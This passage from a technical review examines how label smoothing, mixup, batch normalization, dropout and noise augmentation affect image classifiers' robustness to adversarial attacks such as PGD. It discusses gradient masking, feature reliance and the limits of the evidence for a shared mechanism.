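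Fu and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the narrow range of the network's scores. With a factor of 0.9, the scores lie roughly between −0.08 and 0.7, compared with −5 and 15 in standard training. The gradients then often lead the attack to a poor local solution, which it can escape with a different starting point or a larger step. Switching PGD to a loss based on the gap between class scores did not help, and the network still had 74.1% accuracy under attack.

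The strongest evidence about features is in the last row of the table, where perturbations computed on a standard network, without access to the smoothed one, still fooled the smoothed network more than 90% of the time. The two networks probably rely on many of the same fragile features, and label smoothing mostly makes them harder for PGD to find. The unnormalized ImageNet network that Galloway and colleagues tested with transferred perturbations showed no sign of this problem.

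Label smoothing can also make adversarially trained networks look more robust than they are. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a deliberately constructed training method in which smoothing masks the gradients, which inflates robustness measured with PGD. Moderate smoothing improved robustness there, but too much reduced it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds plain label smoothing inadequate for adversarial training on hard images and proposes scaling the smoothing to each image's difficulty.

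Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, offer a more recent explanation for why smoothing might help. They found that regularizers with softened labels made the activations just before the final layer shorter and better aligned with the centre of their class. They also report that one-step attacks succeeded less often on well-aligned images. This explanation has the same problem of units as the margin theorems. Better alignment inside the network need not mean a longer distance in pixels, because the earlier layers may stretch a small change to the image.

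### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% car has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "car". Claims that it improves robustness were also first based on one-step attacks. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) reports that mixup raised the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method from 36.3% to 71.5%. A version that blends hidden activations reached 77.5%, above the 56.1% listed for adversarial training with PGD, but it did not significantly improve accuracy against PGD.

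*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) gives a theory in which the mixup loss approximately bounds the loss under attack. It compares trained WideResNets on 1,000 SVHN images, again using the one-step attack. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), this attack is used most often to test mixing augmentations, but its rankings are inconclusive because different methods do best on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

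*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of training images that mixup altered. Mixup lowered the clean error but raised the error under all four PGD attacks (budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, each with 10 and 100 steps). Ordinary augmentation with crops, flips and small colour changes lowered the clean error more than mixup did and left the networks less vulnerable. Adding artificial images from a generative network hardly changed the clean error, yet those networks were among the hardest to attack, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to how the networks ranked under attack.

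The same experiments also measured how often the prediction changed at 1,000 random points a fixed distance from each image. It changed most often with mixup. On CIFAR-10, then, both mixup and BN raise clean accuracy and lower robustness to PGD and random noise. Both can also look robust under a one-step attack, as Benz and colleagues found for BN, but these similarities do not prove a common cause.

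### A shared preference for features that vary little

Some theory may connect these methods. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, compare label smoothing and mixup with weight decay on data with two predictive features. One varies little within a class, like a fixed background, and the other varies more but separates the classes better, like the object itself. They prove that linear classifiers trained with label smoothing or mixup come to rely almost entirely on the low-variance feature as its variance shrinks. Weight decay puts at least half of the squared weight on the high-variance feature.

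Label smoothing's link to BN is exact in the linear case. With two classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the loss on an image is lowest when its score is $2.94y$. A classifier that gives every training image this score minimizes the loss and is a uniform-margin classifier. On the two-pixel images above, label smoothing therefore leads to the same boundary as BN, 0.1 from every image.

Chidambaram and Ge tested their theory on photographs of aeroplanes and cars. They set one colour value in the top-left pixel to +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, in the training images only. Logistic regression with label smoothing or mixup learned to use this value alone, and had a high error on unaltered test images at every setting they tried. The error was much lower with weight decay. The label-smoothed and mixup classifiers would have had nearly perfect accuracy on test images altered in the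 same way, but an attacker could have reversed their predictions by changing that value by 0.2.

Chidambaram and Ge obtained the same result with a small neural network on MNIST digits, where each class had its own faint background colour. These experiments concern misleading cues in small datasets, not adversarial attacks on deep convolutional networks, and they acknowledge the limited scale. The advantage of weight decay also depends on the high-variance feature being the better one.

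### Dropout and Gaussian noise

Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, and Gaussian-noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images. For a linear classifier with squared error, one can work out the effect of each exactly. Noise of variance $s^2$ adds a penalty of

$$s^2\sum_j w_j^2$$

to the expected loss, which is weight decay in pixel units. Dropping a share $q$ of the inputs, and scaling up the rest to compensate, adds

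$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathbb E[x_j^2].$$

This second penalty scales each weight by the size of its feature's values, much as weight decay after a BN layer does, so it penalizes a large weight only lightly if the feature's values are small.

In the two-feature example, training with noise of standard deviation 0.1 would lower clean accuracy from 92% to 88% and raise accuracy under the L2 attack from 8% to 64%. Dropout would not move the decision boundary. A developer who judged by clean accuracy would reject the noise and see no difference with dropout.

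Whether deep networks behave this way is less certain. Dropout usually acts on hidden layers, where its effect on pixels depends on all the earlier layers. *Batch Normalization Explained* compares BN's jitter to dropout but does not measure how dropout affects robustness, and the analogy alone does not show which features either one encourages.

### How far the case of batch normalization generalizes

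Regularizers should be judged by what they make a network rely on as well as by test accuracy, because BN and mixup both raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 while reducing robustness. These examples do not establish a general rule that whatever raises clean accuracy reduces robustness. Ordinary augmentation improved clean accuracy more than mixup did and reduced robustness less. Weight decay made the MNIST networks of Galloway and colleagues much more robust while slightly lowering their clean accuracy.

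Some newer regularizers more directly target what a network learns. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) reports that its regularizer gives better robustness than standard training and two earlier regularizers, in tests that included AutoAttack. The regularizer in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) penalizes memorization of individual training images. On ImageNet, it improved a vision transformer's accuracy under one-step attacks, PGD and a self-tuning version of PGD. Mixup also reduced memorization in that work, so reducing memorization cannot be enough on its own to make a network robust to PGD.

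The evidence that BN, mixup and label smoothing share a mechanism is weak. Studies measured their effects with different networks, budgets and attacks, so the effect sizes are not comparable. BN also acts differently from the other two, because it changes how easily training can find a feature, while they change the training objective. In this literature, only studies of BN have trained matched networks on data built to contain one kind of feature. The claim that mixup and label smoothing change which features a deep network uses rests on experiments with small models and planted cues, and on how deep networks respond to attacks.
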